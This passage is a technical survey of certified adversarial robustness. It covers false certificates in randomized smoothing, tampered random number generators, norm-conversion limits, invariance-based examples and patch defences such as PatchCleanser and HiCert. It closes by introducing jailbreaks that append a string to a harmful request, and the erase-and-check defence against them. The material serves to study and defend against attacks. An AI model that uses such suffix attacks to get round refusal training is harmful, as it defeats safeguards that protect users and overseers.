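Jin and colleagues also reported successful rounding attacks on randomized smoothing, in addition to those on linear classifiers and verifiers described in the previous section. They used an ordinary small network that separates the MNIST digits 0 and 1. For each certified image, they found a promising change, generated 1,000 variants that differed only in the last digits of their numerical values, and ran the smoothed classifier on each. The attack counted as successful if the majority vote no longer went to the original class for any variant within the certified radius. The table gives the share of certified images attacked successfully.

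| Noise level σ | 100 votes | 10,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 8.81% | 0.38% |
| 5 | 17.00% | 2.56% |
| 7 | 21.11% | 4.79% |

Most of these rates are far above the failure probability of 0.1%. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the result and suspect that it comes from sampling. A certificate covers the idealised classifier, not each finite vote, so to refute it, an attacker must show with a confidence bound that the true majority has changed. This matters more when the attacker tries many variants, because one of them may lose the vote by chance.

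To estimate the size of this effect roughly, suppose the correct class has a true share of 60% for every variant. A vote of 100 copies then goes against it about 2% of the time, so around 20 of 1,000 variants with fresh noise would look like adversarial examples. With 10,000 votes, a 60% share almost never loses, but a 51% share still loses about 2% of the time. Luck alone would therefore produce success rates that fall as the number of votes rises but do not reach zero, as in the table, whereas rounding errors do not shrink with more votes.

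Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their attack's success rate relates to the failure probability, so their experiment is weak evidence of false certificates in ordinary smoothed networks. Voráček and Hein note that if the attack works, it only strengthens the case for sound sampling.

### Discarding some of the noisy copies

Later work did find false certificates on an ordinary image classifier, although rounding did not cause them. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) examined AuditVotes, a defence that ignores noisy copies on which the base classifier has low confidence. The remaining copies no longer follow a Gaussian distribution, but AuditVotes still puts their vote share into the Gaussian formula.

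A one-dimensional example shows the error. Suppose σ = 1 and the defence keeps only noisy copies below −1, which vote for class 0, and above 1, which vote for class 1. At the input −0.1, class 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But by symmetry the majority changes at 0, only 0.1 away. The vote share is divided by the probability of keeping a copy, which also changes as the input moves, and the smoothing proof does not account for this change.

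Khilji and colleagues tested the released CIFAR-10 model on 128 images, chosen without looking at the model's output. For 12 of the images, they found an altered input inside the stated radius that the model classified differently. Unlike Jin and colleagues, they confirmed each case with fresh samples and confidence bounds that limit the overall chance of error to 0.1%.

Dividing the votes by the number of all copies drawn, including the discarded ones, corrects the error. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, this correction lowers certified accuracy from 60.1% to 32.0%. The same model without discarding reaches 39.2%, so the apparent benefit of discarding came from the faulty calculation. Khilji and colleagues, citing Voráček and Hein, state that they did not validate noise generation.

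### Manipulated random numbers

Sound sampling still needs fair random bits. Most machine-learning software gets them from a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic program that expands a starting value, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) studied an attacker who controls only this generator, not the model or the image. Such an attacker could tamper with a software library, the hardware or a cloud service that supplies the noise.

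They consider such access realistic because there is a precedent in cryptography. The US National Security Agency promoted Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator with a hidden weakness, and the company RSA then made it the default in one of its encryption libraries.

An attacker may want to inflate the radius to make a fragile prediction look safe, or reduce it to make the system abstain or to lead the operator to use more computation on a larger sample.

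Dahiya and colleagues certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 votes per image. They first replaced the Gaussian noise with other distributions, then made small changes inside the random number generator that distorted the noise less visibly. One change produced too many positive values, and another concentrated the noise near zero. The table compares the new and original radius of each image whose predicted class stayed the same.

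| Noise used for certification | Radius not increased | Radius more than 1.5 times as large | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 32% | 35% | 14 times |
| Positive half of a Gaussian | 24% | 28% | 76 times |
| Laplace | 80% | 9% | 6 times |
| Only two values (Bernoulli) | 88% | 7% | 10 times |
| Lopsided, strongest version | 24% | 28% | 81 times |
| Lopsided, mildest version | 34% | 9% | 18 times |
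| Concentrated near zero, strongest version | 14% | 26% | 41 times |
| Concentrated near zero, mildest version | 22% | 7% | 6 times |

Concentrating the noise near zero inflates the certified radius because weaker noise changes fewer votes, while the formula still multiplies by the σ that the operator believes is in use.

The paper's headline figure is a certified radius that grew 81 times, but that radius must have started below 0.01, because with 10,000 votes and σ = 0.25 no certified radius can exceed about 0.80. The share of images with moderate increases is a better guide to the danger. Dahiya and colleagues did not search for adversarial examples inside the inflated radii. They rely on an ImageNet experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which attacks succeeded 17% of the time at 1.5 times the certified radius and 53% of the time at twice the radius. The inflated certificates are no longer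 proven, and many are probably false, but the experiment does not measure how many.

Some of the attacks would be easy to notice. Uniform noise cut the number of correct answers from 374 to about 140. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 59.4% with Laplace noise and to 62.8% with half-Gaussian noise, although the paper describes these losses as nominal. Concentrating the noise near zero is harder to spot, because even the strongest version left accuracy at 74.0%.

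### Randomness tests and standards

The usual check on a generator is a set of 15 statistical tests published by NIST, the US standards institute. The paper's detailed results show that whether these tests detect the attack depends on the sample size, although its abstract states that they fail to detect it. Three of the tests detected every manipulated generator on sequences of a million bits. For example, 299 of 1,000 sequences from the mildest lopsided version passed the test that compares the numbers of zeros and ones, against the 980 that NIST expects. The mildest attacks became detectable only above about 100,000 bits, but NIST's recommended minimum for these three tests is only 100.

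A failed test does not prove tampering either. The unmodified Mersenne Twister, Python's default generator, failed nearly all the NIST tests in the same experiment.

Testing the finished Gaussian noise works better against some of the attacks. With 5,000 values, the Shapiro–Wilk test, which measures how closely a sample follows a Gaussian, detected every lopsided and concentrated version except the mildest concentrated one. Repeating the test 1,000 times detected that one too, even with samples of 100 values. None of the six normality tests was best against every attack, and one rejected an unmodified generator at 100,000 values.

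Dahiya and colleagues therefore want a separate randomness standard for machine learning. It would apply several tests to the distribution that a program actually uses, with about 100,000 values for Gaussian noise. They argue that a cryptographically secure generator is not enough, because an attacker can also tamper with the code that turns its output into Gaussian noise. Developers would have to treat that code as security-critical and open the generator's design to outside scrutiny. The NIST tests take hours, so the standard may also need a lighter set of tests to detect attacks on a running system.

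A weak random number generator can undermine a certificate even if nobody tampers with it. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) surveyed popular machine-learning frameworks and found seeds taken from a fixed string or the system time. Anyone who learns the seed can compute all the noise in advance. The certificate's failure probability then no longer holds, because it assumes that nobody chooses the input with knowledge of the noise. The same risk arises if an operator reuses stored noise for many images and that noise leaks.

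Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGuard, a tool that finds insecure random functions in a library and replaces them while the program runs. In their tests on PyTorch, replacing functions flagged in advance slowed programs moderately, and testing the random numbers during execution slowed them much more. *High-Speed Secure Random Number Generator Co-Processors for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Egan, 2024) proposes dedicated hardware instead, because secure generators are still poorly integrated with the graphics processors that run most networks.

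## Changing the distance measure or the certified radius

An ℓ2 radius that looks large can shrink to less than one brightness level per pixel when the certificate is converted to another norm. Increasing the radius can also be harmful, because a large enough radius includes images that people would put in a different class.

### From one norm to another

Suppose a model has an ℓ2 certificate of radius r, and an attacker changes each of the d input values by ε. The squared changes add up to dε², so the altered input lies at an ℓ2 distance of ε√d from the original. The certificate covers this attack only if ε√d ≤ r, so it guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d.

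A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and the square root of 3,072 is about 55.4. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5/55.4, or about 2.3/255. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size has 150,528 values, with a square root of about 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 guarantees only about 0.66/255, which is less than the 1/255 step between neighbouring values in an ordinary image file. The ImageNet certificate covers an attacker who changes any 65,000 values by one step, but not one who changes all 150,528.

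Converting an ℓ2 guarantee into an ℓ∞ guarantee of 8/255 on ImageNet requires an ℓ2 radius of about 12. With 100,000 votes, the largest radius that sampling can certify is 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2, over three times the whole range from black to white. On CIFAR-10 the required radius is 1.74, and the classifiers trained with plain noise described earlier certify between 6% and 13% of images at that radius. More recent training methods for smoothing do better, but bound propagation certifies about 35% at 8/255 without any conversion.

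Cullen and colleagues give the general rule. The ℓq norm of a change is the q-th root of the sum of the q-th powers of the individual changes, and ℓ∞ is the limit as q grows. A certificate of radius r in the ℓs norm guarantees this radius against an attacker limited in the ℓq norm:

r × min(1, d^(1/q − 1/s)).

An ℓs certificate of radius r also holds at radius r in ℓq if q is smaller than s, so an ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 is also an ℓ1 certificate of 0.5. If q is larger than s, the radius shrinks as the number of input values grows. An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 gives an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, or about 0.03, because an ℓ2 attacker can put the entire change into one value.

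The certificate guarantees the converted radius, but the model's true radius may be larger. The toy classifier from the first section has an exact ℓ∞ radius of 0.2 at the point (0.6, 0.2). Converting this gives an ℓ2 radius of 0.2, but the true ℓ2 radius is 0.28. An attack that succeeds beyond the converted radius therefore doesn't refute the original certificate.

### Noise designed for other norms

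Conversion loses so much that it seems better to choose noise that suits the attacker's norm. When Cohen and colleagues introduced the Gaussian certificate, they suspected that other kinds of noise would give similar guarantees for other norms, and they were right for ℓ1. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) derived certificates for many noise distributions and got the best ℓ1 results by drawing noise uniformly from a cube. On ImageNet, uniform noise certified 42% of images at an ℓ1 radius of 2.0, compared with 26% for the Laplace noise used before.

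In 2020, four groups found that for every ℓq norm with q above 2, the certified radius shrinks with the input dimension d in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/q), which is 1/√d for ℓ∞. Dividing a Gaussian certificate by √d already achieves the ℓ∞ rate, so specially designed noise can improve the radius by a constant factor at best.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives one of the shortest proofs. It covers any noise drawn independently for each input value from the same continuous, symmetric distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The proof constructs a base classifier that has the required share of votes at the original image but loses them quickly under attack. The version for two classes and an ℓ∞ attacker is as follows.

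1. Let S be the sum of the noise over all d values. Because the noise values are independent, S has variance dσ², so its typical size is σ√d.
2. Take a base classifier that looks only at the sum of the input values. It returns class A if noise or an attack has raised this sum by less than a threshold t, and class B otherwise. Choose t so that A receives a share p of the votes at the original image, with p above one half. The probability that S is at least t is then 1 − p.
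3. Let the attacker raise every value by ε, which adds dε to the sum. Once dε is larger than t, more than half of the noisy copies are over the threshold and the majority changes to B. A certificate that relies only on p therefore cannot have a radius above t/d.
4. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean. Since S is symmetric, the inequality gives 1 − p ≤ dσ²/(2t²), which rearranges to t ≤ σ√(d/(2(1 − p))).
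5. Divide by d. The certified ℓ∞ radius is at most σ/√(2d(1 − p)).

The attack succeeds because the small changes all go in the same direction and add up to dε, while the random noise partly cancels and its sum grows only as √d.

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and a vote share of p = 0.99, the bound is 16.3/255 and the converted Gaussian certificate is 5.4/255. Other noise with the same σ and p could therefore certify a radius at most about three times as large. Chebyshev's inequality becomes loose when p is close to 1, so Kumar and colleagues proved a second bound for a family that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise. Together, the two bounds imply that no noise in this family can certify a radius four or more times as large as the Gaussian one when p is at least 0.7.

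Uniform noise, which works best against ℓ1 attacks, does far worse than these bounds allow. If each value receives noise between −b and b, the possible noisy copies of an image fill a cube. When the attacker moves every value by ε, the shifted cube overlaps only a fraction (1 − ε/2b)^d of the original, which falls very quickly in high dimension. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the certified ℓ∞ radius is below 0.15/255 even if the vote is unanimous, so uniform noise gives almost no protection against ℓ∞ attacks.

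A different noise shape could still help if networks classified images more accurately under it, because p would be higher. Kumar and colleagues tested this by training new CIFAR-10 networks for several shapes. The share of correct votes depended on σ but hardly on the shape.

Hayes (2020), in *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees*, tried noise whose shape matches the attacker's norm and derived a certificate for the ℓq norm for every whole number q. For ℓ4 on CIFAR-10, with noise of standard deviation 0.5 and p = 0.99, this certificate gives a radius of about 0.10, smaller than the radius of about 0.16 obtained by converting an ordinary Gaussian certificate. Part of the gap comes from the proof technique, which is not the tightest available.

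### Limits for any kind of noise

The proof by Kumar and colleagues assumes that the noise is independent across input values. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, dropped this assumption. They showed that for noise to protect every possible base classifier against ℓ∞ attacks, its variance must grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the input values. Since pixel values stay within a fixed range, the noise overwhelms the image as d grows.

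Their theorem establishes how fast the required noise grows, but it is too loose to show how much noise a real photograph needs. For an ImageNet image at a radius of 8/255, where the top class leads by half of the votes, the theorem requires a standard deviation of at least 0.6 for the noisiest value, while the Gaussian method needs about 18.

Yang and colleagues objected that a need for large noise is only indirect evidence, because it doesn't prove that accuracy must suffer. Their own theorem covers any smoothing scheme that relies on vote shares alone, including schemes that choose different noise for each input. It makes two demands:

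- If a class has a vote share above one half by a set amount, it must keep at least half of the votes everywhere within distance ε.
- For any two inputs at distance 1 or more, some base classifier must still have clearly different vote shares after smoothing.

Together, these requirements mean that ε must shrink as 1/√d in the ℓ∞ norm and cannot grow with the dimension d in the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms.

The requirement on distant inputs is fairly strict for ℓ∞, although Yang and colleagues call it very mild. Two photographs that differ in a single value, 0 in one and 1 in the other, have an ℓ∞ distance of 1. The theorem requires the smoothed system to preserve this difference, although no practical classifier needs it. Noise that grows with √d would erase such a difference but could still preserve one spread over many pixels.

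Large images contain many differences of this kind, which is why Cohen and colleagues expected them to tolerate more noise. Neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information, so averaging them removes part of the noise. If σ can grow in proportion to √d without reducing accuracy, the certified ℓ∞ radius does not shrink. Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at three resolutions, up to 32 by 32 pixels. At a fixed σ, networks classified noisy images better at higher resolution, and this gain outweighed the loss from higher dimension.

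The gain largely disappeared when Kumar and colleagues compared different datasets. An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, but at σ = 0.25 its typical certified ℓ2 radius was not much larger. Its ℓ∞ radius was therefore smaller by nearly the full factor of √49 = 7. Some of this difference arises because ImageNet has 1,000 classes instead of ten, which makes the task harder. Kumar and colleagues regard this added difficulty as part of the problem, because people generally use high-resolution images for tasks that need the extra detail.

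At a fixed σ, the ordinary Gaussian certificate for the ℓ2 norm does not shrink with dimension, even though a later result appears to extend the limit to that norm. *Completing the Picture* (Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2021) proved upper bounds on the ℓ2 radius that contain a factor of 1/√d, for all continuous noise distributions that are symmetric about the origin. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), which tries to ease this limit, restates one of the bounds as a certified radius of less than 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a share of about p of the noise. For Gaussian noise in high dimension, that ball has a radius close to σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel and the bound is about 5σ. The bound becomes restrictive if the total length of the noise has to stay constant as d grows.

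### Ways round the limits

These theorems all concern certificates that must hold for every base classifier consistent with the observed votes. A method that uses more information about the base classifier can rule out the worst cases. Yang and colleagues mention an algorithm by Dvijotham and others that obtains larger radii by computing additional statistics, but it is about 100 times slower than methods that only count votes. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) similarly adds votes from a second noise distribution. Current certificates compare one class against another, and Yang and colleagues left open whether a certificate that considers all classes together could do better.

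Blum and colleagues suggested reducing the number of dimensions before adding noise. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) does this by smoothing in a low-dimensional space that leaves out statistically unimportant features of the data. This removes many directions in which an attacker could move the input. The projection is less likely to help against the attack in the proof above, which raises every value by the same amount. That attack changes the image's overall brightness, which most projections of photographs would keep.

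Methods that analyse the network itself, such as interval bound propagation and Lipschitz certificates, avoid the limits on smoothing. They have their own difficulties with large networks, so the best method depends on the radius and the image size. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Blum and colleagues certified 62.6% of images in 2020 by dividing Gaussian radii by √d, compared with 54.0% for the best non-smoothing result they listed. Well-tuned certified training has since reached 64.5%. The two approaches were close at this small radius even after the conversion, but bound propagation is well ahead at 8/255.

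### Rotations and other geometric changes

Rotations and shifts usually fall outside certified pixel distances, and no choice of q solves this. Moving a white stroke 20 pixels tall one pixel sideways on a black background turns 20 pixels white and 20 black, which is an ℓ2 distance of √40, or about 6.3, and an ℓ∞ distance of 1. Covering rotations requires a separate certificate that limits the angle instead of the pixel distance.

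Cullen and colleagues recommend judging defences by how many kinds of attack they cover, which may mean accepting the extra computation of several certificates for one input. Patches, which can change the pixels in a small area by any amount, also need their own certificates. Attackers can use large, smooth changes to obtain certificates for misclassified images, a separate problem covered later.

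### When the radius is too large

A larger certified radius is better only while every image within it belongs to the same class. For example, when pixel values range from 0 to 1, every image is within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5 of the same uniform grey image. A model with certificates of radius 0.5 for both a three and an eight would have to classify the grey image as both. Smaller radii can also reach into another class, as Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

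Tramèr and colleagues study invariance-based adversarial examples, in which a small change alters the true class of an image but not the model's answer. Ordinary adversarial examples do the reverse. If the altered image lies inside the certified radius, the certificate guarantees that the model will make this mistake.

They tested this on MNIST, using people's judgements as the true class. Their program took a test digit and searched the dataset for a similar-looking digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts to align the two. It then altered the test digit by the full ε to make it resemble the other one. The program produced 100 images for each setting. One of the researchers also altered 50 random digits by hand, using an editor that enforced the same limit on each pixel.

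Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. People's judgements were reliable, since everyone gave the same answer on 98 of the 100 unaltered images and over 90% agreed on the other two.

The researchers compared people with a certified defence, a published network with a certified accuracy of at least 87% at ε = 0.4. The table shows how often people saw a new digit and how often the network agreed with them on the altered images, whether or not the alteration succeeded.

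| ε | Attack | People saw a new digit | Certified network agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | automated | 21% | not reported |
| 0.3 | by hand | 26% | not reported |
| 0.4 | automated | 37% | 60% |
| 0.4 | by hand | 88% | 12% |

The paper's introduction gives 60%, while its results section gives 63%. On the same automated images, the network returned the original test label 96% of the time, so it behaved almost exactly as certified.

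The low agreement results more from the radius than from this particular network. A model that keeps its original answers can agree with people only on the images where people also kept theirs. People did so on 63% of the automated images and 12% of the handmade ones, which almost exactly matches the agreement the researchers measured. Any other model with valid certificates for the same digits at ε = 0.4 would have scored about the same.

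The problem also affects results at ε = 0.3, a standard radius for MNIST. The attacks found a class-changing image for at least a fifth of the digits, so a model that always agreed with people could be certified on at most about 80% of them. The networks described earlier have certified accuracies of about 94%. Their proofs can all be valid, but for roughly one digit in seven or more, the certified region must contain an image that the network gets wrong by human standards. This estimate is rough, because 26% of the handmade images is only 13 digits, but it still makes a lead of 0.15 percentage points at this radius look unimportant.

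### Why training rewards excessive robustness

Certified accuracy uses the label of the original test image for the whole region around it, so a model is not penalised for ignoring a real change of class. Tramèr and colleagues explain how a network can learn to do this and still classify ordinary test digits well. MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white. One feature that helps to identify an eight is the number of pixels brighter than one half. Changes of up to 0.4 rarely push a pixel across that threshold, so the feature is very robust, although people do not use it to recognise an eight.

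They also trained networks against attacks of different sizes, from 0 to 0.4. The larger the attacks used in training, the less often the network agreed with people on the images whose class had changed. The effect appeared even in networks trained at radii below 0.1, and it also appeared on changes larger than the training radius. For example, a network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on images altered by 0.3 or more.

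The undefended network was also unreliable, agreeing with people on only 33% of the successful attacks at ε = 0.3 and 51% at ε = 0.4. A network trained against attacks of size 0.3 agreed on 0% and 16%, respectively. These percentages come from small numbers of images, so the existence of a gap between the defended and undefended networks is more certain than its size.

Adding small rotations and shifts during training helped somewhat. Networks trained this way were harder to make robust at large ε, and their predictions matched people's more often. Those trained for large radii still did worse than the undefended network.

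### Whether a better norm would help

Tramèr and colleagues argue that changing the norm cannot remove the trade-off. They call a distance measure aligned with the true classes if, for every input, all inputs of the same class are closer to it than all inputs of other classes. The ordinary norms do not meet this condition, because a digit moved slightly sideways can be further from the original than a digit with a new stroke that turns it into another number.

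If the measure is not aligned, some input x is closer to an input of another class than to some input of its own class. Suppose the nearest image of another class is at distance 2 from x and an image of the same class is at distance 3. No certified radius around x guarantees the right label for both images. With a radius of 1.9, the model may still misclassify the image at distance 3. A radius of 3 covers that image but also forces the model to misclassify the one at distance 2.

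An aligned measure would solve this, but finding one is as hard as the original classification problem. Given one labelled example from each class, the example nearest to any new input under such a measure would always be from the correct class, so a program could classify every input perfectly. A simple formula such as an ℓq norm is therefore very unlikely to be aligned for any realistic task.

This argument shows that no single radius can protect against every mistake, but not that small certificates are harmful. A radius smaller than the distance to the nearest image of another class never forces an error, though it leaves some images unprotected. The claim that even modest robustness makes networks ignore real changes is based on the MNIST experiments, not on the proof. The safe radius also differs between images, so one ε for a whole dataset can be too large for some digits and needlessly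 small for others.

### Evidence beyond MNIST

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which researchers had achieved strong robustness at large radii. Its digits are also unusually easy to turn into one another by adding or fading a few strokes. They changed the digit that people saw in 55 of 100 images by altering an average of about 26 of the 784 pixels, with no limit on how much each pixel could change.

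Replacing the object in a photograph usually requires a larger change than current certificates cover. In two ImageNet examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changed the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry changed it by 22. Most certified radii on ImageNet are around 1 or below. Random noise with the same ℓ2 norm as either replacement is almost invisible, so the norm clearly does not measure what people see. But an ImageNet certificate's radius would have to be many times larger to include such replacements. Images with very small objects may be an exception, because hiding a small object takes a smaller change.

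The margin is narrower on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues cite experiments in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably misled people and changes of 32/255 could turn images of one class into another. Certified training usually targets 2/255 or 8/255, well below these values. However, some researchers have already tried to train uncertified networks to withstand changes of 32/255.

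## Certificates that assume how large the altered part is

Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign alters a small part of the image but can alter that part completely. A limit on distance describes this attack badly, because turning a black square of 32 by 32 pixels white moves a colour image by an ℓ2 distance of about 55, far beyond the radii that current methods certify. For patches, researchers therefore use a threat model in which the attacker may give the pixels in one region any values and place the region anywhere, but the region cannot exceed a stated size. Some defences for language models make a similar assumption about how much text the attacker adds. If the altered part is even slightly larger than assumed, the certificate is still true but does not cover the attack.

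### Double masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) certifies images against patches by hiding parts of the picture. The patch's location is unknown, so the defence uses a fixed set of blank masks, arranged so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever the attacker puts it. The method works with any classifier.

1. Apply each mask to its own copy of the image and classify the copies. If they all get the same class, return it.
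2. Otherwise, take each copy whose class differs from the most common one. Add every mask in turn as a second mask and classify the results. If they all keep the copy's class, return that class.
3. If no copy passes this test, return the most common class from step 1.

An image is certified if the classifier gives its unaltered version the correct class under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. If an attacker then adds a patch, one mask covers it completely. The copy with that mask is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so it gets the correct class. The copies in step 1 therefore cannot all agree on a wrong class. A copy with a wrong class cannot pass step 2, because one of the second masks hides the patch and the classifier then gives the correct class. Step 3 cannot return a wrong class either. If the most common class were wrong, the copy with the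 hidden patch would have been tested in step 2 and passed, because adding a second mask never changes its class.

The proof holds whatever the patch contains, even if the attacker knows the classifier and all the masks. The check needs the true class, so researchers use it to measure certified accuracy on labelled test images, not to certify new ones. Every step also needs a mask that covers the whole patch. Without one, all the copies in step 1 contain pixels that the attacker chose, and the proof no longer applies.

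### A patch one pixel too wide

Each mask has to be larger than the patch, because the masks sit only at certain positions. The designer chooses the number of masks per axis, and two formulas give their spacing (the stride) and their size:

stride = (image side − patch side + 1) / masks per axis, rounded up

mask side = patch side + stride − 1

For an image 224 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch and six masks per axis, the stride is 193/6 rounded up, or 33, and the mask side is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. Along each axis the masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last placed so that it ends at the image's edge. This makes 36 masks for the whole image.

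These masks can fail to cover a patch 33 pixels wide. If the patch starts at pixel 32, it occupies pixels 32 to 64. The first mask ends at pixel 63 and the second starts at pixel 33, so each leaves one column of the patch visible. The same thing happens at starting positions 65, 98 and 131. Across both axes, no mask fully covers the patch at about 4% of all positions. This small share offers little protection because the attacker chooses the position.

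The certificate does not cover these positions, but an attack there would not necessarily work. Some masked copies show only a one-pixel-wide strip of the patch, which may be too little to mislead the classifier. The gap is also easy to close in this example. If the designer enters a patch side of 33, the stride becomes 32 and the mask side stays at 64, because rounding the stride up had left enough slack. 36 masks of the same size then cover the larger patch once some of them move by a few pixels. A 34-pixel patch would need larger masks.

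### Larger patches and other shapes

Bigger masks hide more of the object, so the model classifies fewer images correctly under every pair of masks. The table gives results on ImageNet for a vision transformer with 36 masks.

| Share of the image the patch may cover | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1% | 66.4% |
| 2% (32 by 32 pixels) | 62.1% |
| 3% | 59.0% |
| 8% (64 by 64 pixels) | 46.1% |
| 25% (112 by 112 pixels) | 20.5% |

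Accuracy on unaltered images falls much less. It was 84.1% with the smallest patch and above 80% with the largest, compared with 84.8% for the undefended network. Overestimating the patch size therefore does little harm in ordinary use. Masks built for a 64-pixel patch also cover every smaller square, but certified accuracy is then 46.1% even if attackers only use 32-pixel patches.

Whether a mask covers a patch depends on the patch's shape as well as its area. A strip 2 pixels wide and 224 pixels long covers less than 1% of the image, but it extends beyond any mask designed for a small square. Xiang and colleagues found six rectangles, from 5 by 224 to 224 by 5 pixels, such that every rectangle covering up to 1% of the image fits inside at least one of them, and built masks for all six. They tested these masks and a version for two separate patches on 500 images from each dataset.

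| What the attacker may add | Certified accuracy, ImageNet | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the image | 68.2% | 92.6% |
| Any one rectangle, up to 1% | 49.8% | 82.6% |
| One square, 2% | 63.2% | 91.2% |
| Two squares, 1% each | 45.8% | 76.6% |

With 500 images, the ImageNet figures have standard errors of about two points, far smaller than the drops. Splitting a 2% patch into two halves lowers the figure by 17 points, although the altered area is the same.

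Covering two patches also takes much more computation. Each mask becomes a pair of masks, and certification has to test every combination of up to four masks. With 36 basic masks there are 66,711 combinations, compared with 666 for a single patch. Even for one patch, prediction with 36 masks took 0.67 seconds per image. Using fewer, larger masks cut this to 0.08 seconds but lowered certified accuracy from 62.2% to 44.3%.

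### Certifying a warning

It is easier to guarantee that an attack sets off a warning than to guarantee the correct answer. The simplest rule warns whenever a masked copy gets a different class from the unmasked image, and certifies an image if all its masked copies get the correct class. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, which also certifies some images whose masked copies are misclassified, provided the classifier's confidence in each wrong answer is below a threshold. HiCert has to warn more often, because it also warns when the classes agree but the confidence for any masked copy is below the threshold.

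The proof again starts from the copy whose mask covers the patch. The attacker cannot affect this copy, so its class and confidence are the same as for the clean image. If its class is correct, it differs from the attacker's wrong class, which sets off a warning. If its class is wrong, its confidence is below the threshold. The copy's class then either differs from the attacker's or matches it with low confidence, and both cases set off a warning.

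For a 32-pixel patch on ImageNet, the network classified 82.5% of images correctly. The table shows how many images were both correctly classified and certified, and how many of the correctly classified images set off a warning despite being unaltered.

| Confidence threshold | Certified accuracy | False warnings |
|---|---|---|
| None (simple rule) | 69.3% | 16.0% |
| 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% |
| 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% |
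| 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% |

At a threshold of 0.8, nearly every correctly classified image is certified, but the system also warns about almost half of them. A system that warned about every image would satisfy the guarantee and be useless, so certified accuracy for warnings means little without the false-warning rate. It is also not comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%, because PatchCleanser guarantees a correct answer.

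HiCert works well on larger patches by its own measure. When the patch grew from 16 to 112 pixels, HiCert kept over 90% of its initial certified accuracy on ImageNet at a threshold of 0.8, while the simple rule kept 66%. The drop was steeper on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where a vision transformer with HiCert kept 63%. Using masks for two patches or for arbitrary rectangles changed certified accuracy by at most 2% and modestly increased false warnings.

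Zhou and colleagues also attacked the defences with real patches. A 32-pixel patch attack succeeded on nearly every ImageNet and CIFAR-100 image that the simple rule could not certify, but on only somewhat more than a quarter of such images in a set of German traffic signs. For the two photograph datasets, a missing certificate therefore usually indicated a real weakness, not just a loose proof.

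### When the patch size is unknown

All these defences need the designer to state a maximum patch size. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, tried to estimate the patch size from the image. Their method runs the double-masking test with masks larger than any patch it allows for, then repeats it with smaller and smaller masks. Once no masked copy gives consistent answers, the masks are smaller than the patch, so the method passes the last size that worked to PatchCleanser.

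This replaces one assumption with two others. The patch must cover at most a quarter of the image, and any visible pixel of it must be enough to mislead the classifier. The second assumption describes the strongest possible patch, but an attacker might gain by using a weaker one. If a patch stops working once a mask hides most of it, the search can continue to masks that are too small. PatchCleanser then receives an underestimate of the patch's size, and its proof no longer applies.

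In the experiments, the simulated patch misled the classifier whenever any of it was visible, so they did not test a patch that fails to mislead it when partly hidden. The method always overestimated the patch's size, which is safe but lowers certified accuracy. On ImageNet, it estimated a 30-pixel patch at 51 pixels, which lowered certified accuracy from 57.9% to 53.3%. It estimated a 50-pixel patch at 85 pixels, and certified accuracy fell from 53.2% to 31.9%. With a 110-pixel patch, certified accuracy fell from 22.0% to 9.6%. A designer willing to assume that the patch covers at most a quarter of the image can instead build PatchCleanser's masks for that size from the start. This certifies about 20% of images and does not depend on how the patch behaves when partly hidden.

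### Added text of limited length

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. Some automated attacks add a string of characters to the end of the request. Erase-and-check, a defence from 2023, assumes that this string has at most a set number of tokens (words or pieces of words).

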